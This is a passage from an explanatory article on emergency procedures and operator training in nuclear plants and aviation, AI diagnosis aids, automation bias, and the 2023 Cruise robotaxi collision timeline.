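In January 2026 Boeing expected the FAA to certify both versions during the year. Airlines have three years from the MAX 10's approval to refit older aircraft, so approval at the end of 2026 would give them until the end of 2029. It is less certain whether the FAA has met recommendations A-19-15 or A-19-16. The NTSB publishes the status of each.

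## Writing procedures and training crews for faults they cannot identify

Even with a short, well-ordered list of alarms, a crew may not be able to tell what has failed. They still have to act, so they need a procedure that works without a diagnosis, and they need practice in using it.

In 1979, reactor crews had no procedure for faults they could not identify. Their emergency procedures were event-based, meaning that each one covered a particular accident, such as a broken steam pipe or a ruptured steam generator tube. The crew had to identify the accident before they knew which procedure to use. The President's Commission found the procedures that applied at Three Mile Island so confusing that operators could read them as supporting the actions they took.

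After the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) action plan required procedures that would let operators control an upset without first diagnosing its cause. The NRC's *Task HF4*, a summary of the reforms that followed, gives this as their aim. These procedures are symptom-based, meaning the crew chooses instructions by the readings they see and not by the name of the fault. According to Westinghouse's *Procedures Development and Maintenance*, the company produced revision 1 of its emergency guidelines, which plants adapt for their own use, in 1983 and revision 2 in 2005.

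### Six functions in a fixed order

*Safety Analysis Background for Farley Units 1 & 2* (1985) explains how one American plant applied the idea. Three barriers keep radioactive material in: the fuel and its metal cladding, the sealed system that holds the reactor's water, and the containment building. The plant's system, based on guidelines from a group of Westinghouse reactor owners, ranks six functions that keep these barriers intact.

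| Priority | Function to protect | Main readings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the nuclear reaction shut down | Reactor power and how fast it is changing |
| 2 | Keep the core cool | Water temperature leaving the core, reactor pressure |
| 3 | Keep somewhere for the heat to go | Steam generator level and pressure, emergency feedwater flow |
| 4 | Keep the reactor vessel and its pipes intact | Reactor pressure and temperature |
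| 5 | Keep the containment building intact | Pressure, radiation and water level inside it |
| 6 | Keep the right amount of water in the reactor system | Pressurizer level, temperature at the top of the reactor vessel |

For each function, the crew works through a status tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the readings. Every path through the tree ends in a colour. Green means the function is safe, yellow means it is not fully satisfied, orange means it is under severe challenge, and red means it is in jeopardy and the crew must act immediately. Every colour except green comes with the number of a procedure for restoring the function. The crew deals with all the reds before any orange, and takes functions of the same colour in the order of the table. For example, a red for containment comes before an orange for core cooling, but after a red for core cooling.

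The last row corrects the mistake made at Three Mile Island, where operators took a high pressurizer level as proof of enough water. The crew now also has to check whether the top of the vessel is hot enough to hold steam.

### One leak under two procedures

Suppose a reactor has shut down and its pressure and pressurizer level are both falling. Water may be leaking out, or the reactor may be cooling too fast, which makes the water shrink. The cause is a small leak, but the crew blames the cooling because it has just been drawing off a lot of steam. The emergency pumps have started automatically. The crew would then proceed as follows under each of the two kinds of procedure, in simplified form.

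| Stage | Event-based | Symptom-based |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a procedure | The crew names the accident as overcooling and opens the procedure for it | The crew confirms that the automatic systems have worked, then answers set questions about the readings |
| First action | They reduce the steam flow and wait for the temperature to settle | They may do the same, if their answers also point to overcooling |
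| Deciding about the pumps | They cut the injection back, expecting the water to expand as it warms | They keep injecting, because the pressure is still falling and the rule for stopping requires it to be steady |
| If the water runs low anyway | Nothing in the procedure concerns a leak, so they have to doubt their own diagnosis | Core cooling turns orange, and they restore the water without having to know where it went |

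The second crew may be just as wrong about the cause, but they do less damage. They still have to diagnose the fault to some extent. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, says operators verify the automatic actions, follow a set logic to diagnose the situation and select a procedure, and only then act. The crew at Farley also began with procedures meant to identify the accident. The status trees were a last resort for combinations of failures that those procedures did not cover.

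That defence takes time to work, because a function has to deteriorate before its colour changes. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines* judged the new approach promising in theory, but also raised the concern that very different accidents can have the same symptoms.

### Where crews still had to think

Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, tested how far crews could rely on such procedures. They ran four scenarios on the training simulators of two plants and analysed 38 runs. The crews, of four or five people, included working shifts and licensed office staff. They took part during their regular retraining, in most cases without knowing what to expect. The researchers then searched the videotapes for actions that the current procedure step had not called for.

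| Scenario | Crews | What the procedures left to the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor water leaks into a low-pressure cooling system | 11 | One step said to find and isolate the leak, but not how |
| The same leak at the other plant, spreading to a further system | 9 | The right procedure existed, but the steps did not always lead to it |
| All feedwater is lost and a relief valve leaks | 8 | No step dealt with the leaking valve |
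| The same, but the crew gets feedwater back | 10 | Some later steps would have undone the recovery |

In the first scenario, the early readings looked like an ordinary leak inside the containment building, and the crews followed the procedures to the instructions for that kind of leak. Six of the 11 crews missed an alarm for high pressure in the low-pressure system, and five of those six also missed the abnormal readings on that system's gauges. The five crews that noticed the alarm all checked the gauges, although no step required it. By the end, eight crews had one explanation that fitted all the evidence, while two thought there were two separate leaks. Three crews replaced an unlikely first explanation with a better one, and each time the better one came from someone other than the person who had proposed the first, as research on fixation would predict.

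One crew in the second scenario got stuck in a loop between two procedures. The pumps were just keeping up with the leak, so the pressure rose slowly and the crew, following the procedure for lost coolant, moved to the one for stopping injection. They stopped a pump, the pressure fell, and under that procedure they had to return to step 1 of the lost-coolant procedure. The second time through, the crew's technical adviser saw that this could go on indefinitely and started looking for a way out.

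In the third scenario, run 15 years after Three Mile Island, a relief valve leaked while its indicator showed it as closed. The crews had already blocked the automatic start of emergency injection, as the procedure required. A written caution allowed them to start it by hand if conditions degraded, and conditions degraded until steam collected in the top of the reactor vessel. Five of the eight crews identified the leak. Six discussed injection, but only one decided to use it. Injection would have made it harder to restore feedwater, so waiting was not obviously wrong, but few crews showed any sign of weighing this tradeoff. Most were looking for an explicit instruction. Six of the eight said afterwards that they had believed they could do nothing about the reactor's condition until it reached a specific limit in the procedures.

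In the fourth scenario, the crews restored feedwater and returned to their earlier procedure, which included a step to close the valves they had just opened. All eight crews that reached this step left the valves open. Another step required injection if the pressure was below 1,830 pounds per square inch. All seven crews that reached it had pressure below that limit but skipped the step, because they attributed the low pressure to cold feedwater shrinking the reactor's water. Five crews were right, but the other two had a leak. One of those two started injection later, when a different limit required it. The other had not started it when the run ended, though its supervisor was working almost alone because his colleagues knew the scenario and could only give him readings.

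Roth and colleagues report that about 10 per cent of crews had trouble finding and dealing with the problem. Failures were more common on particular diagnoses. Three of eight crews missed the leaking valve, and three of 11 finished the first scenario without a good explanation. These figures don't predict how often crews fail in service, because the researchers designed the scenarios to find gaps in the procedures, and later guidelines closed at least one of those gaps by adding a direct route to the right instructions for the first leak.

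### Comply or judge

The case for strict compliance is stronger than those results may suggest. Roth and colleagues concede that in all four scenarios, a crew following every step by rote would eventually have reached an instruction that prevented severe core damage. Procedure writers have computer models and months to work with, while a crew has minutes. Crews that trust their own judgement over the procedure can also be wrong, as were the two that withheld injection during a leak.

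However, the action that the procedures eventually require can come late. In the third scenario, the water in the reactor vessel would have fallen below 40 per cent on the gauge before the procedures required anyone to act. The guidelines were also never meant to work by compliance alone. Their user's guide warned that a crew returning to an interrupted procedure would need judgement to avoid undoing a critical step.

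Better-written procedures can close some gaps, but probably not all. In the second scenario, the symptoms that had appeared by the time crews got to a certain step determined whether they could reach the right procedure, and nobody can write procedures that cover every possible timing.

A rule of absolute compliance isn't really workable, so procedure writers need to decide which departures to allow. In the fourth scenario, the crews that left the feedwater valves open knew for certain that they had opened them on purpose, while the crews that skipped injection relied on a diagnosis, which two of the seven got wrong. It seems reasonable, then, to let a crew skip a step that would reverse its own deliberate action. Before skipping a protective step because of a diagnosis, the crew should have someone name a reading that would prove the diagnosis wrong, and check it.

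### Procedures on a computer

A computerised procedure shows the current step with live readings beside it, and some versions also work out which step comes next. In a 1995 study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Converse asked eight two-person teams of licensed operators to handle accidents on a scaled-down reactor facility. They made half as many errors with the computer as with paper, but took longer to start the procedure. The study covered only eight teams and two accidents, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

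If the screen fails partway through a procedure, the crew loses its place. They may not know which steps were still open or which limits the computer was monitoring, and a paper copy of the procedure doesn't show either. A simple precaution is to print the step number and any open items each time the procedure changes. Crews also need to practise switching to paper partway through a simulated accident.

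Crews using computerized procedures can lose a chance to check readings together, even while the computer works, because the reading is already on the supervisor's screen and nobody has to say it. With paper procedures, the supervisor reads a step aloud and an operator calls back the reading, so everyone hears it and anyone can object.

Operators can miss a wrong branch in a procedure more easily than a blank screen. One step in the leak procedures had crews check for a broken steam pipe by judging whether the pressure in the steam generators was stable or rising. In the second scenario, six of the nine crews reached this step with the pressure falling. Four of them answered "stable", in line with their training, because they were cooling the reactor on purpose and knew why the pressure was dropping. A computer that only compared the readings would have registered the fall and sent the crews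 looking for a break that did not exist.

Crews also take wrong branches. In the feedwater scenarios, three of 20 crews missed an instruction to change procedures and continued in the wrong one. All three caught the mistake within two steps because the next action did not fit their understanding of the plant's condition. Crews also read ahead, went back and kept other procedures open for guidance. A computer that shows only the current step would remove much of what they used to catch such mistakes. The computer should instead show the reading and the rule behind each branch, and let the crew see where the other branch leads.

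### Why a scheduled fault is easy

Crews learn to spot a step that makes no sense by meeting unexpected situations, and much simulator training includes few of these. A pilot who knows that today's session includes an engine failure at take-off doesn't need to notice or diagnose it, and so practises only the actions. The pilot may even start those actions in response to the instructor's tone of voice or the exercise's place in the session, cues that will be absent on a real flight. This probably explains much of what Casner found when he presented familiar faults to airline pilots in unfamiliar ways.

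Landman and colleagues tested the remedy in a later experiment, *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018). Twenty pilots practised handling control problems in a simulated aircraft that most of them hardly knew. Ten practised on predictable problems with little variation, while the other ten practised on varied problems that were hard to anticipate. Then every pilot faced a surprise problem that required the same knowledge. The unpredictable group had taken longer to identify failures during practice, but they understood and handled the surprise problem better. The groups did not differ significantly on two control tests, which the researchers included to check that the unpredictable group had not just become used to surprises or to the controls.

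The result is encouraging, but each group had only ten pilots. The researchers changed predictability and variety together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The test also came soon after the practice, while airline pilots may go months between sessions. A 1998 experiment by de Croock, van Merriënboer and Paas had a similar result for process plants. People who practised troubleshooting with different kinds of fault mixed together did better on new faults than people who practised one kind at a time.

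An instructor who judges training by how smoothly the session goes will therefore tend to choose the worse method.

Varied training scenarios still need a purpose, and Roth and colleagues recommend building each one around a difficult judgement, such as telling a leak from the effects of cooling. They also want crews to learn why the procedures are ordered as they are and how one leads to another, which the technical adviser needed to know to escape the loop.

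### When the emergency system is the fault

Crews also need practice with an emergency system that does the wrong thing. An instructor could build an exercise around the invented pump from earlier, which starts when gauge A reads LOW and stops when it reads FULL.

1. Choose the wrong action and its cause. Here gauge A sticks at LOW, so the pump keeps running after the tank is full.
2. Simulate the cause, and let the effects follow. If the instructor only forces the pump to run, the crew will not see the false low-level alarm or anything else that depends on gauge A. Boeing's simulator test of the 737 MAX had this flaw.
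3. Leave honest evidence somewhere in the room. A second gauge with its own sensor could read FULL, or water could appear in the overflow drain.
4. Work out how long the crew has before the overflow does harm, and write down what counts as a good response. Ask another instructor to try the exercise, to make sure that it can be solved.
5. Build a twin that starts identically but has a real leak, so that the pump is right and stopping it would empty the tank.
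6. Choose between the two at random, vary when they happen, and run some sessions in which the pump does nothing unusual.

The paired drill, in which the tank really is empty, matters most. A crew that trains only on false starts will learn to switch the pump off, and may one day do so when the pump is needed.

During early runs, the instructor can freeze the simulator and ask questions. Each person should write down an answer before anyone speaks, because otherwise the rest of the crew will adopt the supervisor's answer.

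| When to pause | What to ask | What to listen for |
|---|---|---|
| Before anything goes wrong | What would start the pump, and what would stop it? | The rule, including which gauge it uses |
| Just after the pump starts | What has the system done, and which reading set it off? | Gauge A by name, and not just "low level" |
| When two readings disagree | What do you think is happening, and what else could look like this? | At least one real alternative |
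| Before the crew acts | Which reading would show that you are wrong, and have you checked it? | A reading that does not come from gauge A |
| After the crew acts | If that was a mistake, how would you know, and how would you reverse it? | That the pump stays off until someone presses RESET |

The instructor has to ask the same questions in both versions. "Are you sure about gauge A?" gives the answer away, and so does pausing only when the crew is going wrong. Pauses also give people time to think that they would not have at the plant, so later runs should have no pauses. Roth and colleagues had their instructors start the debriefing by asking whether anyone had known about the scenario beforehand. This is worth copying, because crews quickly tell other shifts about a good scenario.

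### Smoke in the cockpit

Current airline training for smoke in the cockpit can fall far short of this. The NTSB (2026) noted that the FAA hears almost daily of flights declaring an emergency because of smoke, but does not require passenger airlines to simulate it realistically. Most of those cases are presumably milder than flight 554, where a bird strike set off the engine's load reduction device. That crew said the surprise, adrenaline and poor visibility were much harder to deal with than anything in their training.

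The NTSB found that the lack of realistic training may slow a crew's response and so delay clearing the smoke. It has called for standard simulations in both initial and recurrent training at every operator that carries passengers for hire.

Standardising the exercise could make the fault predictable again. If every airline simulates a bird strike on the left engine just after take-off, pilots will soon hear about it from colleagues and arrive knowing which checklist to use. The standard could instead specify how thick the smoke is and how quickly it arrives, and let the instructor choose where it comes from, when in the flight it starts, and whether the first checklist clears it.

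## Adding AI that suggests a diagnosis

A crew can use a symptom-based procedure to keep a plant safe without identifying the fault, but someone still has to find the cause. A diagnosis aid is software that reads the plant's sensors and suggests what has failed, sometimes with an explanation or a recommended action, and the operators decide whether to believe it.

### How a diagnosis aid works

Real accidents are too rare to train a model on, so engineers mostly use a simulator. They make a list of faults, simulate each one many times, varying its size and the plant's starting condition, and label every recording with the fault's name. The model takes in a stretch of sensor readings, perhaps the last two minutes from 200 sensors, and gives each fault on the list a score. Training adjusts the model until the right fault usually scores highest. The engineers then test it on simulated runs they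 kept out of training.

The test runs come from the same simulator and the same list of faults as the training runs, so a result such as "90 per cent correct" measures how well the AI diagnoses new runs of faults it has already seen. It is little evidence of how well the AI would diagnose a fault that nobody thought to simulate.

Other aids rely partly on knowledge that engineers wrote down. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, describe one for a simulated formaldehyde plant. Its core is a diagram of causes and effects, based on expert knowledge and the physical equations of the equipment. From the evidence so far, the software calculates how probable each possible state of the plant is. It then compares the available actions by their expected utility:

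EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) × P(h | e)

Here *a* is an action, *h* is a possible state of the plant, *e* is the evidence, and *U* measures how good the outcome would be. The sum is over all possible states. A second component, trained by trial and error, computes the control setting to recommend.

The best action may not match the most likely cause, just as it can be right to leave an emergency action running when it is probably unnecessary. If a leak is unlikely but ignoring one would do great harm, the AI may still recommend adding water. An operator who sees only the recommendation may well conclude that there is a leak, so the display should show the diagnosis and the action separately.

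Some newer aids add a language model, which can explain a diagnosis in ordinary sentences. AIwire (2024) describes one from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. A rule-based program checks what passes between the language model and the diagnosis software, which should make the language model less likely to add a plausible but false detail. In a trial at the laboratory's liquid-metal facility, which tests components for sodium-cooled reactors, the system correctly identified faulty sensors and explained the problem.

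*Large language model agent for nuclear reactor operation assistance* (2025) gave a language model a larger job. The agent could carry out commands and adjust operating settings. In one experiment, it had to deal with an abnormal concentration of boron, which is added to reactor water to absorb neutrons. In the other, it had to write a new procedure modelled on an existing manual. Like Argonne's test, these experiments measured what the software could do, not whether a crew diagnoses better with it.

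### The faults that aids find hardest

A diagnostic aid is likely to be weakest on rare accidents, failed sensors and combinations of faults. Engineers have few real accidents to check a simulator against, so the simulation may be wrong, and a model trained on it will learn the error. The list of simulated faults may also be incomplete. A model trained in 1978 on broken pipes, but not on a valve stuck open at the top of the pressurizer, would probably have learned that the pressurizer level falls when a reactor leaks. It could then have made the same mistake as the operators at Three Mile Island.

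A broken sensor can also produce a pattern that resembles a fault in the plant. If the model was trained only on data from working sensors, it can only attribute the false reading to a plant fault. A gauge fed by the same sensor will then seem to confirm the model's diagnosis.

Some systems try to detect and correct bad signals before making a diagnosis. This helps with ordinary sensor failures, but in an unusual accident a true reading may look wrong, and correcting it would remove the best evidence.

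Combinations of faults are hard because there are so many. A list of 50 single faults gives 1,225 pairs and 19,600 sets of three, and the faults in each combination can vary in size, order and timing. Engineers can simulate only a small sample. The automatic emergency system adds more possibilities, since the readings after a leak depend on whether every pump started.

Experienced operators recognise most ordinary faults without help. They would most like a second opinion on unusual faults, where the AI's suggestions are least dependable.

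### What happened when people used them

Abbas and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment with an aid for abnormal events in nuclear plants. The 32 participants were graduate students who had backgrounds like those of new operators and had passed qualification tests. With the aid, they made 25 per cent fewer errors and took 25 per cent less time to decide.

The results from the formaldehyde plant are more mixed. The experiment that found a benefit from alarm filtering also compared two groups of 21 people, mostly master's students. Both groups had filtered alarms and on-screen procedures, and one also had an AI aid that detected the fault early, warned of the consequences and gave a shortened list of recovery steps.

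Amazu and colleagues found that people with the aid reacted and recovered faster in the two simpler scenarios, a failed pressure controller and a failed nitrogen supply. The two groups' error rates did not differ significantly, though in the second scenario the consequences were less serious with the aid.

In the third scenario, which had an alarm flood, people with the aid acknowledged more alarms but did not differ significantly from those without it on the other measures. The researchers fitted two statistical models to the data, and the results differ on whether the aid helped during the flood. The estimated chance of success was 31 per cent with the aid and 36 per cent without it in one model, and 45 and 43 per cent in the other.

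The researchers' observations during the sessions may explain part of this. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, report that several people did not notice the AI's suggestion at first. Many preferred the ordinary procedures, and some turned to the aid only when they realised they had no time to follow a procedure in full. Others tried to follow the procedures and the aid at once, thought the two conflicted, and gave up on the aid.

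The aid's steps were a shortened version of the procedure, adapted to the situation, so at least some of these apparent conflicts were probably not real. A designer could avoid them by putting the suggestion inside the procedure and marking which steps it skips and why.

An aid can also slow people down. In *Evaluating Technicians' Workload and Performance in Diagnosis for Corrective Maintenance*, Shin, Rothrock and Prabhu (2024) asked people to repair an electric circuit that represented part of a machine tool. The 45 participants were college students with no relevant experience, not technicians. Four of the circuit's nine components were faulty. One group used a fault tree, which led them through the components in a fixed order, and another saw a list of all nine with each one's probability of failure. A third group, recruited later, had no aid.

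| Support | Average time | Checks made | Good parts replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 390 seconds | 6.6 | 0.60 |
| Fault tree | 477 seconds | 8.2 | 0.20 |
| "AI" probabilities | 563 seconds | 8.1 | 0.46 |

The differences in the last column could easily be due to chance. More importantly, the researchers assigned the probabilities at random instead of having an AI calculate them, but made sure that anyone who followed them would find all four faults in eight checks. Checking the components in random order would also take eight checks on average, so the advice was useless. The experiment shows how consulting a useless aid hinders diagnosis, and the students did better by using their own judgement. A good aid would have saved some checks, but it would still have taken time to read and click through.

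None of these results comes from licensed operators. The experiments with licensed crews described earlier tested computerised procedures and clearer displays of ordinary automation. Those tools generally helped, but they did not suggest a diagnosis that might be wrong. *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) notes that AI models for nuclear diagnosis have performed strongly, but that there has been little discussion of how to present their results to operators.

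Licensed operators would probably gain less than students from suggested diagnoses of familiar faults, because they already make fewer mistakes. They may also be better at spotting a bad suggestion. Designers would have to test both guesses before relying on them.

### An assistant that leaves things out

Even correct advice takes time to hear. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026) tested whether a voice assistant could save time by leaving out what its listener already knew. The researchers preregistered the experiment, recording their plan before collecting the data.

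The 114 participants, recruited online, each monitored four simulated delivery drones. The screen showed 24 numbers, including each drone's battery, altitude and wind speed, which changed every 2.25 seconds. In each scene of about 17 seconds, three or four numbers became critical, and the participant had to click on them. Nothing changed colour or flashed, so participants had to read the numbers or understand a spoken alert. Before each scene, a briefing described either 75 per cent or 30 per cent of the coming problems.

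One group of 56 had a standard assistant, which named problems in full, in the order they arose, until it ran out of speaking time and could only beep. The other 58 had a planner that used a model of what the listener knew to choose which problems to mention, when, and in how much detail. For example, the planner could say just "battery low" if the briefing had covered drone 3's battery, but otherwise it would name the drone too. Everyone completed 20 scenes.

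| Problems detected | Standard assistant | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| All scenes | 78.5% | 85.8% |
| Scenes with a full briefing | 82.4% | 85.7% |
| Scenes with a sparse briefing | 74.5% | 86.0% |
| Problems that arose late in a scene | 47.3% | 89.5% |

The gain came almost entirely from scenes with a sparse briefing, and the difference after a full briefing was not statistically significant. People with the planner were better at telling real problems from harmless readings, so they did not find more problems just by clicking on everything.

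Listeners also understood the short alerts, finding a correct problem after 95.3 per cent of them, compared with 97.9 per cent of full alerts. A short alert lasted about 1.7 seconds and a full one about 2.8. Listeners needed some of the time saved to work out which drone the alert was about, but on average they still clicked about half a second sooner, counting from the start of the alert.

The planner used its speaking time differently, giving an alert for 94 per cent of the problems that the briefing had left out, compared with 38 per cent for the standard assistant. Late in the scenes, the standard assistant had no time left and announced none of the 332 problems, while the planner announced 83 per cent.

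This is why the study can't isolate the effect of shorter wording. Das and colleagues acknowledge that the planner differed from the standard assistant in which problems it announced and when, as well as in wording. The faster clicks after short alerts don't show that shorter wording helped, because the planner used short alerts mainly for problems the listener already expected. A fairer test would have two assistants announce the same problems at the same moments, one in full and the other in short form followed by silence. If the two groups did equally well, the benefit would come from what the planner did with the time it saved.

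After each scene, participants marked which of the 24 numbers they believed had been critical. People using the planner had acted on more problems, but they showed no reliably better understanding of what had happened. The average difference in error was tiny and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.55). One participant said that "each one was forgotten as the next came up". The researchers can't tell whether people forgot what they had understood or never understood it.

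This hardly mattered for the drones, because each scene ended after a few seconds, but it would matter a great deal at a handover. An operator who has responded correctly to ten alerts may be unable to tell the next shift which equipment failed, in what order, and what is still unresolved. The captain of Air France 447 needed that kind of account when he returned to the cockpit. Das and colleagues warn that good performance in the moment does not establish the understanding a handover requires.

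A designer could keep the short alerts and have the system log a full version of each one, with the time and the operator's response. The outgoing and incoming operators could then go through the log together, which would also reveal anything the outgoing operator had missed.

In the experiment, the researchers controlled the briefings, so the planner's estimate of what people had been told was always right. In a control room, the software would have to estimate what an operator had noticed and still remembered. If that estimate were wrong, an alert like "pressure low" could send someone to the wrong tank. Both assistants' alerts were also always true, so participants never had to decide whether to believe them.

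### Automation bias

People using an aid may follow its recommendation despite evidence against it, or miss a problem because the aid did not report it. Researchers call both tendencies automation bias. Even careful people can develop it, because checking an aid that has been right many times in a row seems like wasted effort, particularly when they have other work to do.

A suggested diagnosis also affects how operators look for evidence, because it gives them an explanation before they have looked at the panel. They can then fixate on it as easily as on one of their own.

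Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, measured this kind of change in a visual search task. Forty-five novices looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags, using the mouse to uncover a small part of each image at a time. For half the bags, an aid first indicated whether there was a threat. It was right 85 per cent of the time, and most of its mistakes were false alarms.

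When a bag contained no threat, novices with the aid searched less of the image before deciding. Novices judged 86.3 per cent of all bags correctly with the aid and 88.3 per cent without it. The drop in accuracy came from harmless bags, which they called dangerous more often when they had the aid. The effect is small, and the novices were already more accurate than the aid, so they had little to gain from it.

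People who had 5 seconds per bag made more mistakes than those who had 10, but Rieger and colleagues found no sign that they depended more on the aid. Earlier experiments with stricter time limits did find greater dependence, so a crew with only seconds to act may still depend more on an aid.

The opposite problem occurred in the formaldehyde experiment, where many people ignored an aid that could have helped them. Designers can't assume operators will trust an aid too much or too little, and the same operators may do both on different days.

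### A good aid on an untrained fault

Suppose an aid correctly identifies 90 per cent of the faults it was trained on. Without the aid, a crew correctly diagnoses 80 per cent of those faults and 60 per cent of other faults. With it, the crew accepts the aid's suggestion unchecked 70 per cent of the time, and otherwise diagnoses the fault as accurately as it would have done alone.

For a trained fault, the crew's chance of being right is

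0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.87

For an untrained fault, the aid is always wrong, because it can only name causes on its list. The chance is

0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.18

The aid raised the crew's success rate from 80 to 87 per cent on trained faults but lowered it from 60 to 18 per cent on untrained ones.

If 5 faults in 100 are untrained, the crew makes about 21 wrong diagnoses without the aid and 16 with it. The aid can still increase the total harm, because untrained faults are likely to be the strange and serious ones. If a wrong diagnosis of an untrained fault does 10 times as much harm as a wrong diagnosis of a trained one, the total rises from 39 units without the aid to about 53 with it.

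Telling the crew to be more sceptical doesn't fix this. When they don't copy the aid, their chance of a correct diagnosis falls by 10 percentage points if the aid was trained on the fault and rises by 60 if it wasn't. If they copied the aid half as often, its benefit and its harm would both halve. To keep most of the benefit and avoid most of the harm, they need to recognise when the aid wasn't trained on the fault.

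### Helping operators notice a wrong suggestion

The usual way of calculating an aid's confidence fails on faults it was not trained on, which is a problem for the obvious remedy of showing that confidence to operators. The scores for the listed causes must add up to 100 per cent, so one may score high even if none of them fits. In this example, the aid assigns three causes equal probability before taking the readings into account. The middle column gives the probability of the current readings if each cause were real.

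| Cause on the aid's list | Probability of these readings | Confidence displayed |
|---|---|---|
| Leak | 0.00200 | 97.6% |
| Overcooling | 0.00004 | 2.0% |
| Failed pump | 0.00001 | 0.5% |

The aid gives a leak a probability of 97.6 per cent because a leak fits the readings 50 times better than the next cause does. But if the readings in a typical leak have a probability of about 0.2, the present readings fit a leak 100 times worse than usual, and the true cause may well be missing from the aid's list.

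It would therefore be more useful to show how well the best explanation fits, with a warning such as POOR MATCH TO ALL KNOWN FAULTS. Suppose the warning appears for 80 per cent of untrained faults and 10 per cent of trained ones, and crews that see it accept the suggestion only 20 per cent of the time.

| | Crew alone | With the aid | With the aid and the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained faults diagnosed correctly | 80% | 87% | 86.5% |
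| Untrained faults diagnosed correctly | 60% | 18% | 42% |

This assumes that the aid is as accurate on trained faults that set off the warning as on other trained faults, which probably overstates its accuracy. The warning barely reduces the crew's performance on trained faults and reverses more than half of the loss on untrained ones. The crew still does worse on untrained faults than it would without the aid, because the warning misses one in five of them and the crew sometimes ignores it.

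Explanations can help if they give operators something to check. In the experiment with unmanned vehicles described earlier, people chose better plans when an AI showed more of its reasoning. But every statement in an explanation may be true even when the diagnosis is wrong. "Pressure and level are both falling" fits a leak, but it fits overcooling just as well. An operator would learn more from "a leak should also raise the humidity in the building, and it hasn't risen". Explanations written by a language model need particular care, because they will probably read just as smoothly when the diagnosis is wrong.

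Another remedy is to have operators record their own diagnosis before they see the aid's. They then search the panel without its suggestion in mind, and any disagreement between the two diagnoses is obvious. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), cited by Das and colleagues, found that making people think before relying on AI can reduce overreliance. People also rate such interfaces worse, so operators may try to bypass them.

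In the worked example, a crew that diagnosed first would correctly diagnose 60 per cent of untrained faults before seeing the aid's suggestion. If they kept a right answer two times out of three when the aid disagreed, they would end up right on 40 per cent of these faults, about as many as with the warning. Diagnosing first only suits crews with time to spare, and it fails if the crew types in a guess just to make the suggestion appear.

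Showing operators several possible causes can help keep them from settling on one too quickly, but a long list takes time to read. Shin and colleagues modelled the steps involved and estimated that showing two causes instead of nine would save 8.4 seconds over the whole repair and reduce memory load by 15 per cent. They did not test this on people. Two causes are probably enough for a busy crew if the display also names a reading that would distinguish between them.

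The list can't include a cause the aid wasn't trained on, however long the list is. The last line should always be "none of these", with the number of the symptom-based procedure to use, so that a crew who doubts every suggestion still knows what to do next.

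## Supervising AI that takes emergency action itself

A crew can reject a diagnostic aid's conclusion before anyone acts on it, but an AI that takes emergency action itself may already have moved a car based on a wrong diagnosis by the time a person sees that diagnosis. The operator still has to judge whether the action was right, but has less information to judge it by than with a system that follows written rules.

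### What a learned component changes

The supervisor of a driverless car can't learn a complete list of the situations in which the car will miss a pedestrian, because even the manufacturer doesn't have one. The international standard ISO 21448 covers harm from vehicles that work as designed but meet a situation the design handles badly, such as fog that hides an object from a camera. *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025), a study by the Dutch research organisation TNO, explains that engineers can't list all such situations in advance. They can only find more of them and make the rest less likely to cause harm.

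A learned component's errors are also harder to recognise. When a written rule acts on data from a stuck sensor, it tends to repeat the same wrong action, and one Lion Air crew used that repetition to confirm that the trim motor was involved. A learned detector may miss a person in one camera frame and detect her in the next, so a second try gives the operator little information.

An update can make the operator's experience out of date. When engineers update a written rule, they can describe the new rule. After retraining a network, they can describe what they meant to improve but may not know which other scenes it now handles differently.

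These differences are real but easy to exaggerate. The pilots in the 737 MAX crashes and the operators at Fukushima could not manage their equipment even though it followed written rules. A learned detector also often feeds a written rule, as in some emergency braking systems, so an operator can still learn how the vehicle responds to each kind of detection.

### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

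Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty one set off from a traffic light beside a Nissan with a human driver. A pedestrian was crossing the far side of the junction against the signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her, threw her in front of the Cruise car and drove off.

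Cruise (2024) filed a report of an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel with California's utilities regulator, together with a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combined the two into a timeline. Its main events are listed below, with times counted from the Cruise car's impact.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
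| −7.7 seconds | The software predicts that the pedestrian will cross the car's lane, and the car keeps accelerating |
| −4.8 seconds | The predicted paths of the pedestrian and the Nissan meet, but the software does not consider a collision between them |
| −2.9 seconds | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 seconds | The software stops tracking her continuously |
| −0.78 seconds | She enters the car's lane, about 21 feet ahead |
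| −0.25 seconds | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and a wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 seconds | The car stops |
| 1.83 seconds | The car starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| 5.8 seconds | The software registers that a wheel is slipping, and the car begins to slow down |
| 8.8 seconds | The car stops for good |

According to Exponent, the car would have missed her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. But the car's second movement matters most here because it was the emergency response.

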